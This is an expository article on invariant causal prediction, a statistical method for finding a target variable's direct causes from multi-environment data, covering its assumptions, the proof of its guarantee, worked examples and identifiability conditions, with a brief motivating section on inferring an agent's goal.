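# Invariant causal prediction: its assumptions, when its guarantees hold, and whether they could hold for an agent's goal

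## What invariant causal prediction is and what it assumes

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) is a statistical method for finding the direct causes of a variable. It uses data from several settings, such as a laboratory before and after an experimenter intervenes, to look for predictors whose relation to the variable stays the same in all of them. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015; journal version 2016) started by asking how predictions from a causal model differ from those of a non-causal model. The two may predict equally well while conditions stay the same. If someone intervenes on the predictors or the whole setting changes, the causal model's predictions will generally remain accurate, while the non-causal model's can be badly wrong.

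Peters and colleagues work backwards from this observation. They test every set of candidate predictors for stability across the settings, keep the sets that pass, and report only the variables that all of those sets share. Under a few assumptions, the chance that the reported variables include anything other than a direct cause is at most a level the user picks in advance.

The variable under study is the target, Y, and the other measured variables are the predictors, X. An environment, e, is a setting that produced one block of the data.

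### Equations, interventions and environments

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and, usually, a noise term. The simplest kind leaves out the noise, like the model of a gas grill in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018):

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
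- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The remaining variables are 0 or 1. Each equation, together with the distribution of any noise in it, is the mechanism of the variable on its left. The gas level and the igniter are the parents, or direct causes, of the flame. The meat is a descendant of the flame because the flame affects it. The knob is an indirect cause of the flame because it affects the flame only through the gas level. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. If the model left out the gas level, the knob would be a direct cause of the flame.

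An intervention changes the mechanism of one or more variables and leaves the rest alone. Suppose the cook pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match, so that the flame is low regardless of the gas level. This replaces the equation for the flame with Flame = 1. The meat comes out rare, and the knob stays where it was. Peters and colleagues also allow interventions less drastic than fixing a value, such as rescaling or shifting a variable's noise. For variables other than the target, they also allow changes to the equation itself.

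Now suppose the target is the flame. A cook always connects the gas and presses the igniter, but turns the knob to high on a random half of the evenings and leaves it off on the rest. In July the cook puts meat on the grill every evening, so raw meat always means there was no flame. In August the cook forgets the meat on a random half of the evenings. The grill is then lit on a third of the evenings that end with raw meat, so the July rule fails. In September a neighbour sometimes borrows the gas bottle, and the knob's position also predicts the flame poorly. The gas level and the igniter predict the flame equally well in all three months.

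July, August and September are environments, though nobody planned them as experiments. ICP's user needs to know which environment each observation belongs to, but not which variables the changes acted on. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) connects such environments to natural experiments, in which researchers observe groups that circumstances have treated differently. One of its examples is David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage, which New Jersey raised and Pennsylvania did not. The two states serve as environments, on the assumption that wages affect employment in the same way in both.

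### Autonomy and modularity

The idea that causal relations are stable was already old by 2015. Econometricians called it autonomy. The statistician Herman Wold, in the proceedings *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, traced the word to the economist Ragnar Frisch, who used it for an economic feature, such as a parameter, that stays the same when other things change. Trygve Haavelmo took up the idea in his 1944 monograph *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*.

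A year before that, Haavelmo had published a method for using it. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, highlights a passage about a government that decides to hold national income at a given level. Haavelmo kept the equations for consumption and private investment and changed only the one for income, adding a term for government spending that adjusts to hold income at that level. Pearl regards this step, changing one equation while keeping the others, as the basis of every formalism for causal inference now in use. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Wold simplified the step by deleting the equation instead of changing it. Pearl's do-operator, which sets a variable to a value and cuts it off from its former causes, grew out of their version.

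The more common word today is modularity. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* defines the condition as the function that produces a variable and the distribution of its errors both staying the same when somebody intervenes on the variable's parents. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, applies the term only to the target, meaning that no environment intervenes on the target's equation, and still calls it the standard autonomy postulate.

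Real systems may not behave this way. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas attributed the predictive failures of large economic models to equations that changed whenever policy did. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) explains that this happens because the many people in an economy can adapt their behaviour to a new policy. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected more broadly that a policy may change many other variables, some of them unforeseen. Pearl replies that the question in such cases is badly posed, and that anyone asking what a policy will do must include its side effects in the description of the intervention.

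That is a fair reply for a modeller who knows the side effects, but users of ICP often don't know them. It helps these users that the method tolerates any number of side effects, as long as none affects the target's mechanism. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* stresses that invariance always holds relative to some set of changes, and a relation that holds under one change may break under another.

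Peters and colleagues contributed a way to use the invariance of causal relations for statistical inference, though they did not present the invariance itself as their discovery. Others soon built on their work. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) names invariant risk minimization as an early example. This method seeks a representation of the data for which a single prediction rule is best in every environment.

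### The invariance assumption in symbols

Write S∗ for the set of predictors that directly cause the target, and X_S∗ for those variables. ICP assumes that in every environment e

Yᵉ = g(Xᵉ_S∗, εᵉ), where εᵉ has distribution F_ε and is independent of Xᵉ_S∗.

The function g and the noise distribution F_ε carry no label e, because they are the same everywhere. The predictors, by contrast, may have any distribution at all in each environment. Peters and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a statement about conditional distributions: given the values of X_S∗, the target has the same distribution in every environment. Any set of predictors with that property is an invariant set. For most of their paper they work with the linear case,

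Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ∗ + εᵉ,

where μ is a constant and S∗ contains the predictors whose coefficients in γ∗ are not zero.

Peters and colleagues deliberately stated the formal assumption without mentioning causes, to keep it purely mathematical, and linked it to causality in a separate, short result. That result shows that if a structural causal model generated the data and no environment involves an intervention on the target, then the target's equation is the same in every environment, so the target's parents satisfy the assumption.

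Bühlmann's review *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) dates this fact to Haavelmo's 1943 paper and notes that it does not settle which other sets are invariant. There may be many. In the grill example, the gas level, the igniter and the knob together form an invariant set, because the knob adds no information once the gas level is known. If the environments are all identical and the variables are jointly Gaussian, every set of predictors passes the invariance test. The method therefore reports only the predictors that all passing sets share.

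### What the guarantee rests on

The bound on false causes needs five things to be true.

The environments must not change the target's mechanism. Using kerosene in the grill one evening breaks this condition, because the flame no longer depends on gas and igniter as it did before. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) also places this requirement only on the target's mechanism; the mechanisms of other variables may change. Sometimes a researcher can check the condition. A biologist who deletes genes one at a time knows which deletion hit the gene under study and can set those data aside. Nobody has comparable knowledge about two American states, so the claim that employers in both respond to wages in the same way is a judgement about economics.

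Causal sufficiency means that no unmeasured variable affects both the target and its measured causes. For example, a cold front might lower the pressure in the gas bottle and also bring a wind that blows at the flame. If nobody records the weather, it is a hidden confounder, and the noise in the flame's equation is no longer independent of the gas level. An unmeasured variable with no direct effect on the target is usually harmless. One that does affect the target directly can be treated as part of the noise, provided that it is statistically independent of the measured causes and that no environment changes it or any of its causes. Wind that is unrelated to the gas supply is not a confounder, but if August is windier than July, the flame's noise differs between the two months and invariance fails.

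Because the noise must be independent of the target's causes, the target also must not affect those causes. For example, if the target is the height of a flame, a cook who turns down the knob when the flame gets too high creates a feedback loop. Peters and colleagues allow some feedback among the other variables, but none that runs through the target.

The target must not affect the environment label either. If somebody sorts the evenings into two groups afterwards by how well the meat turned out, the grouping is based on a descendant of the flame, and the groups will differ in ways that have nothing to do with any intervention. Splitting the data by a recorded variable is legitimate if that variable is not downstream of the target. Timing often settles this, since whatever came before the target cannot be its effect. Joint Causal Inference, a framework that adds the environment to the causal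 model as one or more context variables, makes a similar background assumption, called exogeneity, that the system under study does not influence the context.

The last two assumptions are statistical. First, Peters and colleagues assume that the observations are independent and that those within one environment come from a single distribution. Sixty readings of one fire, taken a minute apart, would not count as sixty independent observations. Second, they assume a valid test, meaning one that rejects a truly invariant set with probability at most α, the error level the user has chosen. The proof of the guarantee requires only that the test be valid, so independence matters mainly because the standard tests rely on it. One of the two tests in the original paper also relies on Gaussian noise.

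### What only the search for causes requires

ICP can satisfy its guarantee without finding any causes, because an empty report contains no false ones. Finding causes requires two more conditions, which the guarantee does not depend on.

The environments must differ enough, and the differences must affect the right variables. With a single environment, the empty set of predictors passes trivially, so the method identifies no causes. Patel splits the requirement for diverse environments into two more precise conditions. Descendant activation requires that every set containing a descendant of the target show a change between at least two environments. August provided such a change for the cooked meat. Parent activation requires the same of every set that leaves out a parent. A collection of environments can meet either condition without the other.

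Faithfulness is the assumption that independences in the data reflect the structure of the causal graph. It fails when one variable influences another along two routes whose effects exactly cancel, because the data then show no dependence between them. In linear models, this requires an exact coincidence of coefficients, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the coefficient values that produce it have measure zero among all possible values.

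The assumption is less safe than that suggests. Patel needs a related non-cancellation condition for parent activation and observes that it can fail in ordinary models, where a shift in one parent moves the target into a range in which the other parents have no effect. In the grill example, on evenings when nobody presses the igniter, the flame is off at every gas level, so changes to the gas supply don't affect it.

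Many other methods for learning causes from data rely on faithfulness for their basic correctness. Montagna and Locatello assume a version of it to recover an entire causal graph. Peters and colleagues list among ICP's advantages that its confidence statements do not require faithfulness, so an unlucky cancellation may make ICP miss a cause but does not make it report a false one.

### Why anyone would try this on a goal

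The targets in the original paper are measured quantities, such as the activity of a gene, and Peters and colleagues do not extend the method to an agent's goals. The extension is appealing because people often describe a goal as what stays fixed while circumstances change. If a commuter drives on most days, takes the train when the road is closed and walks when it snows, an observer who has seen all three will conclude that the goal is to reach the office, not to drive. Someone trying to identify an artificial agent's goal has a similar problem, because the goal may have coincided with several other things in the conditions observed so far.

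The likeness to the grill, where cooked meat and gas level both predicted the flame in July, is suggestive. But it is only an analogy until someone specifies the target variable, and "goal" can mean more than one thing. The difficulty Lucas raised about economic policy also applies here. Agents respond to a change of setting, and the new setting may change what they want as well as what they do.

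## Theory: the procedure and the proof of its guarantee

To run ICP, a user needs data on the target and the predictors, a label showing which environment each observation came from, and an error level α, such as 5%. The procedure is short:

1. For every subset S of the predictors, including the empty set, test at level α whether S is an invariant set.
2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject.
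3. Report the predictors that belong to all of the kept sets, in other words the intersection of those sets.

With p predictors there are 2ᵖ subsets, so three predictors require 8 tests and ten require 1,024. In the linear version, the hypothesis for a set S is that a single list of coefficients and a single noise distribution fit every environment. The coefficients must be zero for predictors outside S, and the noise must be independent of the predictors in S. For the empty set, the hypothesis is that the target has the same distribution in every environment.

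The search can stop early once the empty set passes, or once two sets with no member in common have passed, because the intersection is then empty whatever the results of the other tests.

If the test rejects every set, no sets are left to intersect, and Peters and colleagues report no causes. Li and Goeman (2024), in *On the error control of invariant causal prediction*, instead report every predictor, because they exclude a variable only when some passing set omits it.

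### An example with one cause and one effect

Suppose that X1 causes Y and Y causes X2:

- X1 = ε1
- Y = X1 + εY
- X2 = Y + ε2

In environment 1, the noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1. In environment 2, the variance of X1 rises to 4 and the other two equations stay the same. The user sees the values of X1, X2 and Y with their environment labels, and wants to know which of X1 and X2 causes Y.

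With unlimited data, a regression of Y on each subset gives these results:

| Set | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | variance of Y is 2 | variance of Y is 5 | No |
| {X2} | slope 2/3, residual variance 2/3 | slope 5/6, residual variance 5/6 | No |
| {X1} | slope 1, residual variance 1 | slope 1, residual variance 1 | Yes |
| {X1, X2} | weights 1/2 and 1/2, residual variance 1/2 | weights 1/2 and 1/2, residual variance 1/2 | Yes |

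The variance of Y is the variance of X1 plus 1, so it rises from 2 to 5 and the empty set fails. The slope for {X2} is the covariance of Y and X2 divided by the variance of X2, which is 2/3 in environment 1 and 5/6 in environment 2, so {X2} fails too. The slope changes because X2 is a noisy measurement of Y, and the regression gives it more weight when Y varies more. The set {X1} passes because regressing Y on X1 recovers the equation that produces Y.

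The last row is less obvious. Given X1, Y equals X1 plus noise of variance 1, and X2 equals Y plus noise of variance 1. Because the two noise variances are equal, the best prediction of Y from X1 and X2 is their average. This calculation doesn't use the variance of X1, so changing that variance doesn't affect the result.

Two sets pass, {X1} and {X1, X2}, and their intersection is {X1}, which is the right answer.

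The set {X1, X2} is just as stable as {X1} and predicts Y better, with half the residual variance. An analyst who chose the stable set that predicts best would therefore mistake X2, an effect, for a cause. {X1, X2} is stable because neither environment changes the mechanism of X2, so the condition Patel calls descendant activation does not hold. If a third environment raised the variance of ε2 to 3, the best weights there would be 3/4 and 1/4, and {X1, X2} would fail too. ICP would report {X1} with or without the third environment.

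### Two tests for invariance

With real data, ICP needs a statistical test of invariance, and the original paper proposes two. Both check whether the regression coefficients and the residual variance are the same in every environment, which is a weaker condition than the whole noise distribution being the same. Using the weaker condition doesn't undermine ICP's guarantee, because an invariant set also meets it. But the tests can miss a change that affects only the shape of the noise distribution.

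The test should compare the variance of the residuals across environments as well as the coefficients. In a simulated example by Peters and colleagues, regressing the target on one non-causal variable gave similar coefficients in both environments. The test rejected the set containing that variable only because the residuals varied more in one environment than in the other.

Method I uses a test that the econometrician Gregory Chow published in 1960 to check whether two linear regressions share the same coefficients. For a given set S, it takes each environment e in turn. It fits a least-squares regression to the data from all the other environments, uses the fit to predict the target in e, and collects the prediction errors in a vector D. If S is invariant and the noise is Gaussian, the quantity

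D′Σ⁻¹D / (σ̂² nₑ)

follows an F distribution with nₑ and n₋ₑ − |S| − 1 degrees of freedom. Here nₑ and n₋ₑ are the numbers of observations inside and outside environment e, |S| is the number of predictors in S, and σ̂² is the residual variance estimated outside e. The matrix Σ accounts for two sources of error, the noise in the new observations and the uncertainty in the fitted coefficients. Method I rejects S if the p-value for any environment is below α divided by the number of environments.

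For an invariant set, the statistic should be close to 1. In the example, regressing Y on X2 in environment 1 gives a slope of 2/3 and a residual variance of 2/3. When the same line predicts Y in environment 2, the errors have variance 1, so with plenty of data the statistic is near 1.5.

Method II fits a single regression to the pooled data from all environments. For each environment, a t-test then checks whether the residuals inside it have the same mean as those outside, and an F-test does the same for the variances. After correcting each test for the number of environments, the method uses twice the smaller of the two p-values as the overall p-value. It is approximate because it treats the fitted coefficients as exact, but it is faster and extends easily to yes-or-no targets through logistic regression.

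Suppose a user applies Method II to {X2}, with equally many observations from the two environments. The pooled slope is 7/9, between the slopes of 2/3 and 5/6 in the two environments, and the residual variances are about 0.70 and 0.85. With fifty observations per environment, a gap of that size is well within sampling error, so {X2} will often pass. Since {X1} and {X2} share no member, ICP then reports no causal predictors.

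*Invariant Causal Prediction* (Meinshausen, 2019), the manual for the method's R package, lists a default test for shifts in the mean and variance of the residuals, an exact test for small samples, and rank-based and Kolmogorov–Smirnov alternatives. Users can also supply any function that compares two samples and returns a p-value. The guarantee is the same for any valid test.

### Why one test carries the whole guarantee

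Theorem 1 of the original paper covers any set S∗ that satisfies the invariance assumption. If the test is valid and Ŝ is the set that ICP reports, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S∗) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof takes only a few lines:

1. S∗ is an invariant set, by assumption.
2. A valid test rejects an invariant set with probability at most α, so S∗ passes with probability at least 1 − α.
3. If S∗ passes, it is one of the sets that ICP intersects. An intersection cannot contain anything that is missing from one of its members, so every reported predictor belongs to S∗.
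4. Ŝ therefore lies inside S∗ whenever S∗ passes, which happens with probability at least 1 − α.

The argument requires only that S∗ pass its test, so ICP needs no correction for multiple testing. A researcher who runs 1,024 tests at the 5% level should expect some errors, but as long as S∗ passes, errors in the other 2ᵖ − 1 tests cannot add a variable from outside S∗ to the report. If the test accepts a set that is not invariant, ICP has one more set to intersect, and the report can only shrink. If the test wrongly rejects another invariant set, the report may grow, but never beyond S∗. In the example, ICP can report X2 only if the test wrongly rejects {X1}.

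Li and Goeman express the same fact in terms of p-values for single variables. For each predictor, they take the largest p-value among all the sets that omit it, and they report the predictor if that value is at most α. If the predictor is not a cause, S∗ is one of those sets, so the largest p-value is at least as big as the one for S∗. Any non-cause can therefore be reported only if the p-value for S∗ is at most α, so the chance of reporting a false cause does not build up with the number of variables. Li and Goeman prove that this rule gives the same report as ICP if ICP follows their convention when every set fails.

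Either convention is compatible with the theorem. If the test rejects every set, it has also rejected S∗, which happens with probability at most α.

The guarantee depends on taking an intersection. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (Mogensen, Thams and Peters, 2022) proposes a related method that takes a union instead. It looks for minimal invariant sets, those that contain no smaller invariant set, and reports every variable that appears in any of them. In theory, the result contains every variable ICP reports and may add indirect causes.

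A union, however, can include non-causes when a test fails to reject a non-invariant set. If {X2} wrongly passes in the example, it counts as a minimal invariant set alongside {X1}, and the union includes X2, which is not a cause of any kind. ICP would have reported nothing. Mogensen and colleagues' guarantee therefore requires a test that detects non-invariant sets as the sample grows, and they divide α by the number of subsets. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, whereas ICP's holds at any sample size for which the test is valid.

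ICP needs a correction when a researcher applies it to many targets. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* describes a yeast study in which the researchers run ICP with each gene in turn as the target and correct for the number of runs.

The proof also assumes that ICP tests S∗, which it may not do if there are too many predictors to try every subset. A user can save time by testing only sets up to a certain size, which is safe if the target has no more direct causes than that. A user can also screen the predictors first, for example with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. If the screening keeps all the true causes with probability at least 1 − α, Peters and colleagues put the overall guarantee at 1 − 2α. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* adds that screening by regression is valid under faithfulness, an assumption the basic method doesn't need.

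Theorem 1 applies to every invariant set, not only to the target's parents. In the example, it also applies to {X1, X2}, where it gives a weaker but true statement. The report is a list of direct causes only if the parents are an invariant set.

### Confidence intervals for the coefficients

ICP can also estimate how strongly each cause affects the target. For every set that passes, it regresses the target on that set in the pooled data and computes a confidence region for the coefficients at level 1 − α, with the coefficients of all other predictors fixed at zero. In both methods the region is a box, and each side is an interval extending a multiple of the standard error above and below the estimated coefficient. The multiple is larger for bigger sets so that the box covers all the coefficients at once. The final confidence set is the union of the boxes from all passing sets.

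In the example, the set {X1} gives an interval around 1 for the coefficient of X1 and exactly 0 for that of X2. The set {X1, X2} gives intervals around 1/2 for both. The combined range for X1 runs from somewhat below 1/2 to somewhat above 1, and the range for X2 from 0 to somewhat above 1/2. These ranges contain the true coefficients, 1 and 0. More data would narrow the individual intervals, but the two sets would still give different ones, because both sets are invariant in these two environments.

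The confidence set contains the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α because it can miss them in two ways. The test may wrongly reject S∗, which leaves the box for S∗ out of the union, or S∗ may pass but its box may not contain the true values. Each event has probability at most α, so the probability that either happens is at most 2α. The same reasoning applies to nonlinear relationships, with confidence bands in place of boxes. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) uses α = 0.1 and so claims 80% coverage.

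The range for a predictor can exclude zero only if every passing set contains that predictor, so it can wrongly exclude zero for a non-cause only if the test has rejected S∗. The probability of wrongly calling a predictor a cause is therefore at most α, while the 2α bound applies to claims about the size of its effect. Meinshausen's manual describes the default α of 0.01 as producing 99% confidence intervals. If the test and the boxes both use that α, the theorem supports 99% confidence for claims that a predictor is a cause, but only 98% for claims about the size of its effect.

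The package also has an option to stop as soon as the empty set passes. This saves time without changing the reported causes, but Meinshausen warns that the intervals then lose their coverage for any value other than zero.

### Empty reports

The guarantee limits how often ICP names a false cause, not how many true causes it misses, so an empty report always satisfies it.

In the population, meaning with unlimited data and tests that make no mistakes, the procedure identifies no causes from a single environment. If environments are added, it still identifies every cause it did before and may identify more.

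ICP may find no causes even when the environments differ greatly. Suppose environment 2 in the example had raised the variance of ε2 and left X1 unchanged. The distribution of Y would then be the same in both environments, so the empty set would pass and ICP would report nothing, however large the change in X2.

So an empty report is not evidence that the target has no causes among the predictors. The environments may have changed the wrong variables, or there may have been too few observations to reject the sets that are not invariant, as with {X2} and Method II above.

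Non-empty reports also call for caution, because α bounds the error rate among all reports, not among the non-empty ones alone. Suppose ICP names at least one variable in 10% of its applications. With α at 5%, the theorem allows a false cause in up to 5% of all applications, which could be half of the non-empty reports. The theorem alone does not rule out this worst case.

Li and Goeman show that ICP's tests often provide more information than its output does. For any group of predictors, the smallest number of them found in any passing set is a lower bound on the number of true causes in the group, with probability at least 1 − α. This again follows because S∗ passes with at least that probability. The bounds hold for all groups at once, so users may choose a group after looking at the results. If {X2} wrongly passes in the example, ICP reports nothing, but each of the three passing sets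 contains X1 or X2, so this method reports that at least one of the two is a cause.

In one of Li and Goeman's simulations, eight of ten predictors were true causes, and each of eleven environments had fifty observations. With α at 5% and the weakest interventions they tried, ICP named 1.37 causes on average, while the new lower bound on the number of causes averaged 3.24. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* had already proposed a special case, called defining sets, which are the smallest groups guaranteed to contain at least one cause.

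Li and Goeman recommend replacing ICP's original report with these bounds, since the bounds always include it and require no further assumptions. That seems right for anyone who can use a statement like "at least three of these ten". The bounds are less useful to a biologist who must choose a single gene for the next experiment.

### Pooling and splitting environments

Researchers often have some choice in what counts as an environment. They may have hundreds of experiments with one observation each, or a single large survey with no experiments.

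The guarantee still holds when several environments are pooled into one. If the target has the same distribution given its causes in each environment, it also has that distribution in the mixture. In the example, pooling both environments makes the distribution of X1 a mixture of a narrow and a wide bell curve, but Y is still X1 plus the same noise.

Pooling environments changes the chance of finding causes. Larger environments give each test more data but provide fewer contrasts, so the set of causes that ICP can identify may shrink. In the example, pooling the two environments leaves only one, so ICP reports no causes. Peters and colleagues suggest either deciding in advance whether and how to pool, or trying several ways of pooling and adjusting α for the number tried.

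Splitting the data from one setting by a recorded variable U is riskier, because U must be neither the target nor one of its descendants. In a structural causal model with independent noise terms, a variable's non-descendants carry no further information about it once the values of its parents are known. With such a U, the target therefore has the same distribution given its causes in every part of the split, whatever function of U defines the parts.

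Peters and colleagues use such a split on records of American school pupils, where the target is whether a pupil earned a bachelor's degree. They divide the pupils at the median distance from a four-year college, which was ten miles. The distance came before the degree, and they assume it has no direct influence on the target. If distance did affect the target directly and were not among the predictors, it would be a missing cause, and the remaining causes would not in general form an invariant set.

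Splitting the data on an effect of the target can make the test reject the true causes. Suppose we split environment 1 of the example into observations with positive X2 and the rest. The true cause, {X1}, then fails the test. Regressing Y on X1 in the combined data leaves residuals that average about +0.46 in the first group and −0.46 in the second, because X2 tends to be high when the noise in Y is high. The empty set also fails, since Y is higher on average in the first group.

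The set {X2} passes, however. Once the exact value of X2 is known, its sign adds no information, so Y has the same distribution given X2 in both groups. {X1, X2} passes for the same reason. The intersection of the two passing sets is {X2}, so with enough data ICP will identify X2, an effect of Y, as a cause in most samples. Theorem 1 still holds, but its guarantee applies to {X2} because {X1} is no longer invariant.

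If the data are instead split on Y itself, with only positive values in one group and only negative values in the other, no set of predictors makes the two distributions equal, and with enough data every set is rejected. ICP then reports no predictors under the original convention, but both X1 and X2 under Li and Goeman's. The two conventions are equally valid while the assumptions hold, but here the original one avoids reporting a false cause.

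This matters most when researchers let an algorithm find the environments. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* permits clustering the observations, provided that the clusters do not depend on descendants of the target. Clustering on every column of the data would violate this condition if the columns included the target or one of its effects. For data recorded over time, the review suggests using consecutive blocks as environments. The date of an observation is not an effect of the target, so splitting by date meets the condition, but the target's mechanism must also stay the same across blocks.

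## Theory: which causes the environments can reveal

ICP's guarantee holds regardless of how much the environments differ, but whether ICP finds the true causes depends on what changes between them. This matters to researchers who can still choose their experiments. Most results assume unlimited data, so they describe the most that ICP could find.

### Experiments that reveal every cause

Theorem 2 of the original paper covers linear systems with Gaussian noise, no feedback and no unmeasured variables. Peters and colleagues start from one environment without interventions and describe three sets of further experiments. Each set is enough on its own to identify all the direct causes of the target.

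Three kinds of intervention can reveal the causes. The first sets each predictor in turn to a fixed value other than its usual mean, so ten predictors require ten experiments. The second disturbs the noise of each predictor in turn, by rescaling or shifting it. The third needs only one more environment, but it must disturb the noise of every predictor at once, each by its own random amount. Gene-knockout experiments can be of this third kind, because they often affect genes other than the intended one.

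To see why fixing values works, suppose that ICP tests a wrong list of coefficients. The residual is then the target's own noise plus a weighted sum of predictors, where each weight is the true coefficient minus the one tried. If there is no feedback, at least one of the predictors with a nonzero weight affects none of the others. The experiment that fixes this predictor alone changes its mean and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged. The mean of the residual therefore changes too, and ICP rejects the list.

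The argument breaks down if the experimenter fixes the predictors at their usual means. Peters and colleagues give a counterexample in which X2 and X3 are both causes of Y:

- X2 = ε2
- X3 = −X2 + ε3
- Y = X2 + X3 + εY

The noise terms have mean 0, and ε2 and ε3 have the same distribution. X2 affects Y directly and also through X3, and the two effects cancel, so Y = ε3 + εY. Setting X2 to 0 makes X3 equal to ε3 and leaves Y = ε3 + εY. Setting X3 to 0 gives Y = ε2 + εY, which has the same distribution. Because Y has the same distribution in all three environments, the empty set passes and ICP identifies no causes, even though the two experiments together fixed every predictor. Setting X3 to 1 would have moved the mean of Y to 1 and ruled out the empty set.

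This system violates faithfulness through an exact cancellation. A near-cancellation is more plausible and almost as troublesome in practice. Suppose all the noise variances are 1 and the coefficient of X2 in the second equation is −0.95 instead of −1. The variance of Y is then 2.0025 without interventions and 2 in both experiments. The empty set is no longer invariant, but detecting this would take an enormous sample.

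In a second counterexample, X is the only cause of Y, and the second environment multiplies the noise in X by 0 or √2 with equal probability. This changes the shape of Y's distribution but not its mean or variance. A test that compares only means and variances, like those in the original paper, will therefore accept the empty set however much data there is.

### One intervention on the youngest parent

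A single intervention is sometimes enough to identify every parent of the target. Theorem 3 shows this for an intervention on the youngest parent, meaning a parent that affects none of the other parents, when all the other parents affect it directly. The result holds even if nobody knows where the intervention took place. It holds with probability one for coefficients drawn from a continuous distribution, so it does not cover finely balanced ones.

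The equations of the first counterexample happen to show how this works, despite their fine balance. X3 is the youngest parent. Let all the noise variances be 1, and let a second environment raise the variance of ε3 to 4. Then:

- The empty set fails because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5.
- {X2} fails because the residual variance also rises from 2 to 5.
- {X3} fails because the slope rises from 1/2 to 4/5.
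- {X2, X3} passes, with both slopes equal to 1 and a residual variance of 1.

ICP identifies both causes, although the distribution of X2 never changed. The set {X3} fails the invariance test because X3 carries information about the missing cause, X2. When the noise in X3 grows, X3 predicts X2 less well, so the slope of Y on X3 changes. If the noise in X2 had been disturbed instead, the distribution of Y would have stayed the same and ICP would have identified neither cause. With less finely balanced coefficients, disturbing X2 would have revealed X2 but not X3.

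Peters and colleagues conclude that, under the theorem's assumptions, intervening on the youngest parent is in a sense most informative. Intervening on a descendant of the target can only rule out that descendant as a parent, and intervening on a variable unrelated to all the others does not help.

So the number of environments matters less than which variables they act on. With stronger assumptions, a few environments can also reveal more. Montagna and Locatello show that two auxiliary environments are enough to identify the entire causal graph, however many variables it contains. They assume that the environments vary sufficiently and that the model is invertible, so that each state of the observed variables corresponds to exactly one setting of the noise terms. ICP requires neither assumption and is designed to identify only the causes of one variable.

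### Reading the answer off the causal graph

Mogensen and colleagues derived an exact formula for what ICP finds in the population, assuming faithfulness and no hidden confounders. Treat the environment label E as a variable with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism it changes. If E does not act directly on the target, ICP reports

PA(Y) ∩ (CH(E) ∪ PA(AN(Y) ∩ CH(E))),

where PA stands for parents, CH for the variables directly affected, and AN for all direct and indirect causes. In words, ICP finds a direct cause of the target in two cases. Either the environments act on that cause directly, or they act on something that it directly affects and that in turn affects the target. X2 was an example of the latter, since the environment acted on X3.

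The formula also shows when ICP will fail. Suppose that W affects V, V affects Y, and the environments change only W. The direct cause V and the target Y then both vary across environments, but {V} and {W} are each invariant, because either one accounts for all the variation that reaches Y from the environments. These sets share no member, so ICP returns the empty set. More data from the same environments will not help, but adding an environment that disturbs V directly would.

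Leaving variables out can also solve this problem. Mogensen and colleagues discuss running ICP only on the Markov boundary of the target, which consists of its parents, its children (the variables it affects directly) and its children's other parents. W is not in the boundary, so the only sets left to test are the empty set and {V}, and ICP reports V. If the boundary is correct, ICP still finds every cause it would have found without this restriction. Estimating the boundary from data carries the same risk as any other screening of the predictors.

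Fokoué (2026), in *sHAIL-Causal*, sets the stricter condition that every parent of the target must have a different distribution in at least two environments. Fokoué calls this condition necessary and describes it as perturbing every parent directly. In a simulation with two causes, two confounded "children" and a decoy variable, ICP's intersection was empty when only the children varied. It contained one cause when that cause also varied, and both causes when both also varied.

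Those results agree with the formula of Mogensen and colleagues for causes that do not affect each other. But the condition is not necessary in general, because ICP found X2 above without any change in its distribution. Fokoué argues that leaving out an unshifted cause adds the same contribution to the residual in every environment, so the test cannot detect the omission. This argument does not account for the case where the missing cause is correlated with a predictor still in the set and that correlation changes between environments.

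A change in each parent's distribution is not sufficient for ICP to identify every cause either. In the W example, V's distribution changes, but ICP misses V. Perturbing every parent directly, as in Fokoué's gloss, is sufficient under faithfulness. It is therefore a sensible goal when designing experiments, but researchers whose data fall short of it may still identify every cause.

### The parents as the smallest invariant set

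These results concern the intersection of the invariant sets. Patel asks which sets are invariant. The set of parents is, and it remains invariant when we add variables that the target does not affect, like the knob in the grill example.

In simulations with eight predictors, Patel's test accepted such sets 92% to 100% of the time, depending on sample size. Invariance alone therefore cannot identify the parents.

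Parent activation rules out every set that misses a parent, and descendant activation rules out every set that contains a descendant of the target. When both of Patel's conditions hold, the only invariant sets are those made up of all the parents, with or without other non-descendants, so the parents alone are the unique smallest invariant set. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) reaches a similar result with three conditions. Two correspond roughly to Patel's, and the third requires that a spurious predictor not exactly compensate for a missing true one. Patel's conditions also cover that case, because each applies even to sets that both miss a parent and contain a descendant.

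Either of Patel's conditions can hold without the other. In the earlier example, X1 causes Y, Y causes X2, and all noise variances are 1 in the original environment. One new environment raises the variance of X1 to 4, and another raises the variance of the noise in X2 to 3. The table shows which sets pass when a researcher compares the original environment with one or both of the new ones.

| | Only X1 shifted | Only X2's noise shifted | Both shifts available |
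|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| {X2} | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| {X1} | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| {X1, X2} | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| ICP's report | X1 | Nothing | X1 |
| Largest passing set | {X1, X2} | {X1} | {X1} |

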